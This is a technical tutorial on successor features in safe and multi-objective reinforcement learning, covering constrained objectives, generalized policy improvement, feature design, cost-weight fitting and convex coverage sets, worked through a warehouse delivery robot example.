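# Successor features for agents whose safety trade-offs can be re-weighted after training

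## Rewards, safety costs and successor features

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, a program that makes a sequence of decisions in an environment. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a new observation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the rule of behavior with the largest expected sum of rewards. The designer writes the reward, usually before training starts. For a robot that carries parcels through a busy warehouse, the designer has to decide how much exposure to forklifts to accept for one more delivery. Training builds that trade-off into the robot's behavior, and an operator who later wants a different one usually has to train the robot again.

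Successor features ease this difficulty by forecasting how much of each measured quantity, such as deliveries or exposure, the agent will collect if it behaves in a given way. To score that behavior under new weights, an operator multiplies each forecast amount by its new weight and adds the results. The forecast stays the same because it doesn't depend on the weights.

### Policies, returns and costs

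The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that transition, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ chooses an action in each state, either deterministically or by sampling from a probability distribution.

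The discounted return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The action value is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

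Action values show how to improve a policy. If an agent knows $Q^\pi$ and always takes the action with the highest value, its new policy does at least as well as $\pi$. This is Richard Bellman's policy improvement theorem, and many reinforcement learning algorithms repeat this step until the policy stops improving.

Safety is represented by a second signal, the cost $c(s,a,s')$, which measures something the designer wants to keep low. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on transferring safe policies from simulators to real robots, gives a typical example, in which the cost comes from collisions with obstacles and the reward encourages the robot to reach its goal. Costs add up over time as rewards do, so a policy has a cost action value $Q_c^\pi$ as well as a reward action value $Q_r^\pi$. The cost limit $b$, which many papers call a budget or threshold, is the largest expected total cost that a policy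 may incur. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed $b$ in a single run.

### The constrained and the multi-objective problem

There are two common ways to state a problem that has both a task and a safety concern. The constrained Markov decision process asks for the most reward subject to the cost limits. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, write it for several costs, each with a limit of its own. With a single cost it reads:

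$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

A common method of solution moves the limit into the objective and multiplies it by a number $\lambda$, the safety weight:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] - b\Big)$$

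Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises it while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, never below zero, while the cost is below the limit. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is the same for all policies, so it does not affect which policy is best. The problem is then an ordinary decision problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$. An operator can also choose $\lambda$ by hand without setting a limit. In that case the same formula expresses a preference about costs but does not guarantee that they stay below any particular level.

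The multi-objective problem starts from a vector of rewards with one entry per objective. A policy's value $\mathbf{v}^\pi$ is then a vector too. A utility function turns the vector into a single number, and the usual choice is a weighted sum, which Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, write as

$$u(\mathbf{v}^\pi, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{v}^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w} = \sum_i w_i v_i^\pi$$

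This problem also becomes an ordinary one once the weights are fixed. The designer can instead leave them open and prepare policies for whatever weights a user chooses later. An agent with adjustable safety trade-offs needs something from both formulations, because its users supply weights while its safety requirements are often limits.

### From features to successor features

Let $\phi(s,a,s')$ be the feature vector, a list of $d$ quantities that the agent measures at each step. The central assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

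$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that assuming the reward is a weighted sum of features does not in itself exclude any reward, since a designer can always make the reward one of the features. The assumption becomes restrictive when the weights change, because every later reward must be a weighted sum of the same features. An operator then cannot penalise something that no feature measures.

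With this assumption the action value splits into two factors. Substitute the weighted sum for the reward at each step. The weights are constant, so they do not vary with time or with the path that the agent happens to take, and they can move outside both the sum and the expectation:

$$Q_{\mathbf{w}}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \cdot \mathbf{w}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big] \cdot \mathbf{w} = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

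The $i$-th entry of the successor feature vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $i$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The derivation depends on rewards and penalties being weighted sums of per-step features. A penalty that starts only when the total exposure of a whole run passes a threshold does not meet this condition, unless the designer finds a further feature that captures it.

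Successor features obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary values, the Bellman equation. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, write the expectation out in full:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\Big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\psi^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

The current forecast equals the features of the next step plus the discounted forecast from the state that follows. Suppose the robot's next move completes one delivery with no exposure, and the forecast from there is 4 more deliveries and 2 units of exposure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its successor features are $(1 + 0.9 \times 4,\ 0 + 0.9 \times 2) = (4.6,\ 1.8)$. Each entry follows the ordinary equation for a value function, with one feature in place of the reward. So, as Barreto and colleagues note, any method that learns value functions can in principle also learn $\psi$. Finding the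 weights is a separate and easier problem. The designer either states them or fits them with a regression that predicts the observed rewards from the features.

Successor features build on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. It is a table of how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and summing the results gives the policy's value. Barreto and colleagues replaced the state counts with totals of arbitrary features, which extended the idea to continuous spaces and neural networks, and added a rule for combining several policies. In 2022 Alegre and colleagues connected this work to multi-objective learning. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) lists universal successor features, which train one model across many weightings, among the most popular frameworks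 for agents that must handle new rewards without further training.

The connection that Alegre and colleagues made is an identity. Let each feature be one objective, so that the vector reward is $\mathbf{R}(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')$. The vector action value of the multi-objective problem is then

$$\mathbf{q}^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)$$

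An algorithm that learns one of these quantities therefore learns the other. Researchers working on successor features can also use existing multi-objective methods to build a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every allowed weighting.

### One forecast for reward and cost

Nothing in the derivation requires the weighted sum to be a reward. Write the reward with task weights and the cost with cost weights, over the same features:

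$$r = \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}_r, \qquad c = \phi \cdot \mathbf{w}_c$$

One set of successor features now yields both totals, $Q_r^\pi = \psi^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w}_r$ and $Q_c^\pi = \psi^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w}_c$. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward gives the policy's score:

$$Q_r^\pi - \lambda Q_c^\pi = \psi^\pi \cdot (\mathbf{w}_r - \lambda \mathbf{w}_c) = \psi^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

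The weighting is the combined vector $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}_r - \lambda \mathbf{w}_c$. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used $\mathbf{w}_r$ and $\mathbf{w}_c$ to transfer policies from one constrained task to another. If reward and cost depend on different measurements, the researchers join the two lists into one longer feature vector and extend the weights to match.

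A designer could instead train one network to predict reward and another to predict cost. Girstl and colleagues object that both networks would have to learn the same dynamics, and that redefining reward or cost would mean retraining them from scratch. With shared successor features, the designer can adjust the safety weight by changing one number and redefine cost by changing only $\mathbf{w}_c$, provided that the features can express the new definition.

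The delivery robot's feature vector has two entries, the deliveries completed and the hazard exposure in each step. The task weights are $(1, 0)$ and the cost weights are $(0, 1)$, so the weighting is $(1, -\lambda)$. The designer has trained four policies. Fast takes the shortest routes through forklift traffic, Cautious keeps to quiet aisles, Middle does some of each, and Idle stays at the charging station. The first two columns of numbers are each policy's successor features, averaged over the robot's possible starting states.

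| Policy | Expected deliveries | Expected hazard exposure | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | **10** | 2 | −38 |
| Middle | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | −17 |
| Cautious | 5 | 1 | 5 | **4** | −1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

At a safety weight of 0, Fast is the best policy. At a weight of 1, the order of the first three policies reverses and Cautious is best. At a weight of 6, one unit of exposure outweighs the five deliveries that Cautious makes, so the best policy is to stay put. The operator obtained all three rankings from the same eight numbers. Middle is not the best policy at any of these weights, but it would be the best of the four under a cost limit of 4, which suggests that choosing a weight differs from setting a limit.

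Published formulas follow different conventions, and a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, multiply successor features by $1 - \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that would turn Fast's exposure of 8 into 0.08, and a cost limit must shrink by the same factor. Alegre and colleagues use weights that are non-negative and sum to one. To use this scheme for the robot, the designer enters exposure as a negative feature and divides the weights by $1 + \lambda$, so a safety weight of 6 becomes the pair $(1/7, 6/7)$. The ranking doesn't change, because the divisor is positive. Feng and colleagues require a safety utility at or above a threshold, rather than a cost at or below a limit, so they add $\lambda$ times the utility to the reward. Subtracting a cost between 0 and 1 from 1 at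 each step converts it to a utility. Over an unlimited horizon, the cost limit $b$ then becomes the threshold $1/(1-\gamma) - b$.

### Choosing among stored policies

Set-max selection is the simpler rule for using several stored policies under a new weighting. At the start, the agent computes $\psi^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w}$ for every stored policy, then follows the policy with the highest score throughout. In the table, this means picking the largest entry in one column.

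Generalized policy improvement, or GPI, makes the choice afresh in every state. The agent looks at each available action, finds the best score that any stored policy gives to it, and takes the action for which that score is highest:

$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, set-max selection commits the robot to Cautious. Halfway through the run, the robot reaches a junction where the main corridor is nearly empty. Fast has the best forecast for entering the corridor, with 4 more deliveries and 1 unit of exposure, for a score of 3. Cautious has the best forecast for the side aisle, with 3 more deliveries and half a unit of exposure, for a score of 2.5. The robot turns into the side aisle under set-max selection but enters the corridor under GPI, which compares all the forecasts again at the next junction.

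The GPI theorem of Barreto and colleagues guarantees that this switching does no harm to the score. Let the agent's estimate of each stored policy's action value be off by at most $\epsilon$ in any state and for any action. Then the policy $\pi$ that GPI produces satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

for every state and action. With exact estimates the last term disappears, and GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy, whatever state the agent is in.

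The reason is easiest to follow if we assume there are no errors. Suppose the agent takes one GPI action in the next state and then follows whichever stored policy gave that action its score. It does at least as well as it would by following any single stored policy from that state, because each stored policy's own next action was among the options that GPI compared. By the same reasoning, no further GPI step lowers the value. In the limit, the agent uses GPI at every step and still has at least the value it started with.

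The error term matters when a neural network estimates $\psi$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated values can lower the guaranteed score by 2, half of what Cautious earns at $\lambda = 1$. This is a worst case, and Barreto and colleagues note that ordinary policy improvement with a single policy has the same penalty.

Zahavy and colleagues proved that, for any weighting and any set of policies, GPI scores at least as high as set-max selection. The size of the advantage depends on the set. Alegre and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated two-jointed robot arm with four targets, while their algorithm added policies to the set one at a time. GPI did significantly better until about the fifth policy, after which the gap closed. They also proved that there is no gap when the set contains an optimal policy for the current weighting,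 because set-max selection already finds that policy and GPI cannot improve on it.

Barreto and colleagues tested successor features with GPI on a longer series of changes. A simulated agent moved through four rooms, collecting objects and heading for a goal. The experimenters drew new values for the three kinds of object every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies, and that method's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. Because the agent kept learning during each task, the result shows faster adaptation but does not isolate the effect of re-weighting.

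The theorem gives a lower bound only on the total score. At $\lambda = 1$ it guarantees the robot at least the 4 points that Cautious scores, but a GPI policy with 10 deliveries and 6 units of exposure also scores 4. Feng and colleagues therefore warn that plain GPI does not guarantee that a policy respects a constraint. The GPI policy also has its own successor features, which generally differ from all the stored ones, so the designer has to evaluate it as a new policy to learn how much exposure it incurs.

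### One policy, one environment

Successor features describe a particular policy. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) lists the assumption of a fixed policy or a fixed list of policies among the limits of the approach. New weights re-score the policies on the list but do not add any. If the designer had trained only Fast and Idle, set-max selection at $\lambda = 1$ would choose Fast with a score of 2, and the table of forecasts would not show that a policy with a score of 4 was possible. GPI might find a better mixture of actions from the two, but the theorem guarantees only a score of at least 2.

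Barreto and colleagues did bound the distance to the best possible policy, for the case where each stored policy $\pi_j$ is optimal for some weighting $\mathbf{w}_j$. If $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length that the feature vector can have, the GPI policy for a new weighting $\mathbf{w}$ falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

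The agent should therefore do well under a new weighting close to one that the designer trained for. The bound is loose, though. Moving the robot's safety weight from 0 to 1 changes the weighting by a distance of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\phi_{\max} = 1$ and no estimation error, the formula permits a shortfall of 200, even though no policy in the table scores above 10. The bound supports training for weightings near those that users will choose, but it is a poor guide to how well a particular agent will do.

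The forecast is also specific to one environment, because the transition probabilities enter every step of the recursion for $\psi$. If a wet floor lengthens the robot's braking distance, Cautious may collect 3 units of exposure where the table shows 1. Every score the operator computes from the old figure is then wrong, and changing $\lambda$ does not reveal the error. Nikulski and colleagues relax the assumption of shared dynamics by giving the transition probabilities their own weights. Their version of the GPI bound adds terms that grow with the mismatch between the old and new dynamics and are zero when the two agree. On unseen combinations of reward and dynamics in a grid world, their method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for a baseline built on universal successor features. The method requires the new dynamics to be a weighted sum of known transition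 features, so it suits a measurable change such as floor friction better than an unforeseen obstacle.

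## Choosing the features and fitting the cost weights

The delivery robot has two features, deliveries and hazard exposure, and an operator can only re-weight those two. Choosing the features is therefore the first safety decision, and the designer makes it before training. The designer lists the harms that might matter while the agent is in use, defines each as a quantity the agent can measure at every step, and checks that every cost anyone may later want is a weighted sum of those quantities. The agent then learns $\psi$ for each policy from experience. Finally, regression fits any task or cost weights the designer has not set by hand.

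### From harms to features

For the warehouse, the list of harms might include hitting a forklift, driving fast near people and blocking a fire exit. Some harms are too rare to measure directly. The robot may never hit a forklift during training, so the designer measures something that comes before a collision, such as how close the robot gets to a moving forklift.

A sensible-looking feature can fail the check on weighted sums. Suppose the designer records the distance to the nearest forklift as a single number, along with a constant feature that always equals 1. An operator later wants a penalty of 1 for every step within a metre of a forklift and no penalty beyond that. If the four distances below are equally common in the data, the best available weights are 0.85 for the constant and −0.3 for the distance.

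| Distance to forklift | Cost the operator wants | Best fit from distance and a constant | Fit from four distance bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1.5 m | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.5 m | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3.5 m | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

A robot that always stayed 3.5 metres away would have a cost of −0.2 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that adds up to a total cost of −20, which could offset a good deal of harm elsewhere. The last column uses four indicator features, each equal to 1 when the distance falls in its band (0–1 m, 1–2 m and so on) and 0 otherwise. Their weights can reproduce any cost that is constant within each band. The designer fixes the edges of the bands before training, so an operator can't later set a limit at 1.3 metres. The robot's single exposure feature is a weighted sum of such indicators, with the weights chosen in advance.

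Indicators also work for objects, with one feature per kind of object. One indicator per state can express any cost that depends on the state, but a large environment would need an enormous number of them. More features also create a larger space of weightings for the stored policies to serve. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, used blocks of cells as indicators in a grid world with 104 states. Finer blocks eventually removed the error in fitting rewards, but with a fixed number of stored policies, the loss from not having a suitable policy grew.

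A designer who combines task features and safety features into one vector, as Feng and colleagues do, should set the cost weights on the task features to zero by hand. Otherwise, if the robot makes most of its deliveries in heavy traffic, a regression over the whole vector may attribute part of the cost of traffic exposure to the deliveries.

### Limits that a sum of costs cannot express

Successor features predict an expected total, but many safety rules limit something other than an expected total. The overview *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits on an expected total from limits on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, and from limits that must hold at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter rule that the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1.

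An expected total leaves out tail risk, the risk of rare but very bad runs. Two policies might both average 7 deliveries and 4 units of exposure, but one collects 4 units in every run, while the other collects 40 in one run out of ten and none in the rest. Their successor features are identical, so they score the same under every weighting. To tell them apart, the designer can add the exposure so far to the state and define a new feature that equals 1 on the step where that running total first passes 10, and 0 on every other step. The feature's undiscounted expected total is the probability of passing 10 in a run. For other measures, such as the average over the worst tenth of runs, designers usually use methods that learn the whole distribution of costs.

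The chance of ever entering a forbidden zone causes a similar problem, because an indicator for the zone counts the steps spent inside it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a limit on the chance of leaving the safe region with a limit on the average probability of being unsafe at each step. Meeting the new limit is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original one. For example, a policy that spends exactly one step out of 101 in the zone on every run is safe 99 percent of the time but always enters the zone. The paper restores the guarantee up to a chosen horizon by adding slack to the limits.

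*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a stricter per-step cost. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of entering the zone during $T+1$ steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most $\delta$, and so is the chance of at least one unsafe step, because that chance can't exceed the expected number. Successor features can represent this cost with just two features, the zone indicator and a constant.

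The rule is conservative, though. With $\delta = 0.05$, it rejects a policy that enters the zone in 1 percent of runs and stays for 10 steps each time, because the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. The argument is exact only without discounting. Otherwise, the true chance can exceed $\delta$ by an amount that shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the paper gives a tighter constant for designers who need an exact guarantee.

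If the robot's first knock ruins a shelf and later knocks do no further harm, a feature that counts knocks overstates the damage. The designer can instead add a bit to the state that records whether the shelf is intact, and set the feature to 1 only on the step that breaks it. The same method gives the exact probability of ever entering a zone, provided there is no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a first entry at step 100 counts for only 0.37. Each added bit doubles the number of states, so tracking twenty shelves multiplies it by about a million.

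A separate mechanism usually enforces rules that must hold at every step. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined successor-feature predictors with a run-time assurance controller, which intervenes when the agent is about to act unsafely. The method improved meaningfully on its baselines only when the controller was present.

### Learning the features from data

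To make features by hand, someone has to name each harm, and the robot needs a sensor that detects it. A robot that receives only camera images may need a network to learn the features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists the usual techniques, including autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct states; contrastive learning, which separates similar from dissimilar states; and latent prediction, which forecasts the next state's features. Girstl and colleagues train their features to predict reward and cost as well as to reconstruct the state and action. The reward and cost losses cover only what the designer already knows about, so how well the features can represent a cost added later depends on what else they happen to retain.

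How well features reconstruct the state is a poor guide to which rewards and costs they can express. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) compared ten kinds of basic features on 13 tasks in a maze and with three simulated walking robots. They trained the agents on recorded data without rewards, revealed a task, and compared each agent's score with that of a standard algorithm trained on the same data with the task's rewards. Laplacian features, which change slowly between states that are close in travel time, did best of the ten, reaching 74 percent of that algorithm's score. Forward-backward representations, which learn the features and the forecasts together, reached 81 percent.

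Some features failed completely in particular cases, which the averages don't show. In the maze, with one set of recorded data, Laplacian features scored 707 and autoencoder features scored 4, below the 9 that a random, untrained network achieved. Touati and colleagues attribute this failure to the coordinates $x$ and $y$, which already describe the robot's position. An autoencoder can reconstruct the position from these two features alone, so training doesn't push it to learn others. But every weighted sum of them has the form $ax + by$, which slopes in one direction across the maze and so can't peak at a chosen point in the middle. A keep-out zone requires the same kind of peak with the sign reversed, so these features couldn't express it either.

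A better set of features need not be larger. On a ring of $n$ positions, the two features $\cos(2\pi s/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi s/n)$ are enough to steer an agent to any goal $g$, because a weighted sum of them gives $\cos(2\pi(s-g)/n)$, which peaks at $g$. But this sum can't be used to measure a cost against a limit, because it falls to −1 on the far side of the ring, where the true cost is zero.

No single way of learning features did well on every task. Features trained to identify the action the agent had just taken scored 432 on one running task, compared with 198 for Laplacian features. On a task where a four-legged robot had to stand, using data from the same exploration method, the action-identifying features scored 248, compared with 966 for an untrained network.

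Later work has narrowed some of these gaps. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, compared eight methods using the same architecture and comparable tuning. On control tasks, average scores ranged only from 591 to 661 out of 1,000 when the agent received joint positions and velocities, but from 293 to 629 when it received camera images. On a second benchmark of navigation and manipulation, with state inputs, success rates ranged from 15 to 39 percent. Laplacian features had the lowest average in all three comparisons, despite their strong results in 2023. TD-JEPA, the method the paper introduces, trains the features together with a predictor of their future totals. It had the highest average in both control comparisons and was close to the best on the second benchmark.

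A simpler objective can also compete. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained features to predict the next state's features. They found that different states came to look more and more alike during training, which shrinks the range of rewards that weighted sums can express. They countered this with a penalty on

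$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top] - I \rVert_F^2$$

which is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equally large. The result was competitive with more complex methods overall, and it beat all of them on five of six tasks where the data covered few of the possible behaviors. It was not uniformly better: on a somersault task it scored 493 and the forward-backward method 977.

Their results also suggest that scores depend heavily on the set-up. An untrained network scored 240 at making the four-legged robot stand, whereas Touati and colleagues had reported 919 with data from the same exploration method. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the number of features (512 and 50).

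All of these benchmarks measure reward, so they don't test how well learned features capture safety costs. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. They applied a forward-backward method, which trains without rewards, to problems with known objectives. It performed poorly against existing multi-objective methods until they guided its training with the observed reward vectors. It seems safer to build features by hand for harms the designer can already name, and to add learned features for costs nobody has thought of yet.

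### Learning the forecasts

With the features settled, the agent learns $\psi$ by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each forecast using the forecast one step later:

$$\psi(s,a) \leftarrow \psi(s,a) + \alpha\big[\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a') - \psi(s,a)\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy takes in the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The target is the sum $\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a')$, which came to $(4.6, 1.8)$ in the earlier delivery example. If the robot's current forecast is $(4, 2)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the update moves it to $(4.06, 1.98)$. Neither reward nor cost appears in the update. If a network is still learning the features, the target changes with them, so Girstl and colleagues freeze the feature network after a set number of steps.

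Training only the product $\psi \cdot \mathbf{w}$ for the weighting that each policy serves, instead of every entry of $\psi$, is a common shortcut that is risky for safety. Touati and colleagues got better performance this way, and the product is enough to choose actions. But Cautious, with 5 deliveries and 1 unit of exposure, scores 4 at $\lambda = 1$, and so does a wrong forecast of 6 deliveries and 2 units. An agent trained this way could therefore predict the correct score even when its cost estimate is off by a factor of two. A designer who wants to compare the cost with a limit should train the full vector.

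### Fitting the weights

When a cost is a stated formula over the features, its weights are already known. Otherwise someone labels a sample of steps with their costs, and least squares gives

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(c - \phi\cdot\mathbf{w})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, c]$$

The same formula with $r$ in place of $c$ gives the task weights. Fitting them takes little data compared with training. Touati and colleagues specified most of their tasks with 10,000 labelled samples, after training on 5 million recorded steps.

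Rare costs need special care because a model can miss them and still have a low average error. If a cost of 1 occurs on one step in a hundred, a model that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.01, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it misses a discounted total cost of about 1. Girstl and colleagues therefore bias a fifth of their training samples toward rare rewards and costs.

More data cannot make up for a missing feature. Suppose the robot blocks fire exits only while it waits in quiet aisles, where it makes no deliveries and meets no forklifts. Both of its features are then zero on every step that causes the harm, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi\,c]$ and the fitted cost weights are zero. Adding a constant feature would not help much. Because forklift exposure and blocked exits never coincide, the regression would give exposure a negative weight, and the robot would get credit for driving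 among forklifts.

Setting the weights by hand has the same problem. Two policies with the same deliveries and exposure have the same $\psi$, and so the same score for every $\mathbf{w}$, even if one blocks an exit all day. To penalize this, the designer has to add a feature for blocked exits and learn its forecast for every stored policy. The designer may be able to compute the new feature from the old logs if they recorded where the robot stood. Otherwise, the robot has to collect new data.

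### How far a fitting error carries

Small errors in the cost weights add up over a long run. Let $\mathbf{w}_c$ be the true weights and $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c$ the fitted ones, and suppose for now that $\psi^\pi$ is exact. The error in the predicted total cost is

$$\big|\psi^\pi\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c - \mathbf{w}_c)\big| \;\le\; \lVert\psi^\pi\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c - \mathbf{w}_c\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c - \mathbf{w}_c\rVert$$

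The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because $\psi^\pi$ is a discounted sum of vectors with length at most $\phi_{\max}$, and $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

Girstl and colleagues scale their features to length 1 and use $\gamma = 0.99$ with a cost limit of 5. An error of 0.01 in the cost weights can then shift the predicted cost by up to 1, a fifth of the limit. The effect is smaller in shorter tasks. Over 100 steps, the discount factors sum to about 63 instead of 100, so the same error shifts the predicted cost by at most about 0.63.

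A designer who knows only $\phi_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ should leave a margin of 1 and accept policies with a predicted cost of up to 4. Middle, with a predicted exposure of 4, would just qualify. Once the forecasts are available, the designer can base the margin on the length of $\psi^\pi$ itself. For Middle's $(7, 4)$, the length is about 8.1, so the same error in the weights changes its cost by no more than 0.081.

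An error in the forecast $\hat\psi$ can add up to $\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}_c\rVert\,\lVert\psi^\pi - \hat\psi\rVert$ to the error in the predicted cost. If the cost is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the error can also grow by up to the largest single-step misfit divided by $1-\gamma$. Di Ventura and colleagues prove a related bound on how much return the agent loses when it uses fitted weights to choose its behavior. The misfit counts twice in that bound because the agent can overrate the policy it follows and underrate a better one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a misfit of 0.01 per step can therefore reduce return by up to 2 units.

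These bounds depend on the largest misfit anywhere, but least squares keeps the average misfit small over the steps in its sample. A policy chosen under new weights may spend its time in states that were rare in that sample. Before relying on a predicted cost, the designer should therefore run the chosen policy under supervision, record the costs it incurs, and refit the weights with those steps included.

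## Building a set of policies that covers the weightings

Accurate forecasts and weights let an operator score the stored policies correctly, but the operator can choose only among those policies, so the designer has to decide which weightings to train for. The designer can't train a separate policy for every safety weight, because the weight can take any value from zero upward. But a few policies are often enough, since one policy can be best over a range of weightings.

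### Convex coverage sets

A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every allowed weighting. Let $\psi^\pi$, written without a state or action, stand for a policy's successor features averaged over the starting states, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of allowed weightings. Alegre and colleagues define the set as

$$\text{CCS} = \{\psi^\pi \mid \exists\, \mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W} \text{ such that } \psi^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w} \ge \psi^{\pi'} \cdot \mathbf{w} \text{ for every policy } \pi'\}$$

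A policy belongs to the set if at least one allowed weighting makes it the best or ties it for the best.

The weights in this definition are non-negative and sum to one, so exposure is again a negative feature and Fast's successor features are $(10, -8)$. Unless otherwise noted, the scores below are still deliveries minus $\lambda$ times exposure. Dividing these scores by $1+\lambda$ gives the scores for weights that sum to one.

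### How SFOLS chooses what to train

Successor Features Optimistic Linear Support (SFOLS) builds a convex coverage set one policy at a time. If we plot score against weighting, each policy's score is a straight line. The best stored score at each weighting is on the highest line, so it forms a chain of straight pieces that bends wherever the best stored policy changes. The weightings at these bends are called corner weights.

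SFOLS trains only at the corner weights and at the extremes, where one feature has all the weight. This is enough because the shortfall, which is the best score any policy could reach minus the best stored score, is always largest at a corner or an extreme. The best reachable score is the highest of a collection of straight lines, so it is a convex curve. Between two neighboring corners, a single stored policy is best, and its score is a straight line. Subtracting that line from the convex curve leaves another convex curve, which is highest at one end of the interval. If the shortfall is zero at every corner and extreme, it is therefore zero everywhere and the set is complete. Alegre and colleagues take this result from a 1988 thesis by Cheng, and it also holds with more than two features.

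The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Put the extreme weightings in a queue with the highest priority.
2. Take the weighting with the highest priority, train a policy for it and estimate that policy's successor features.
3. If these successor features are new, store the policy. Delete from the queue any weighting where the new policy beats all the earlier ones, because the old corner there no longer exists.
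4. Find the corners that the new policy creates, estimate how much training at each could gain, and add them to the queue with that estimate as their priority.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

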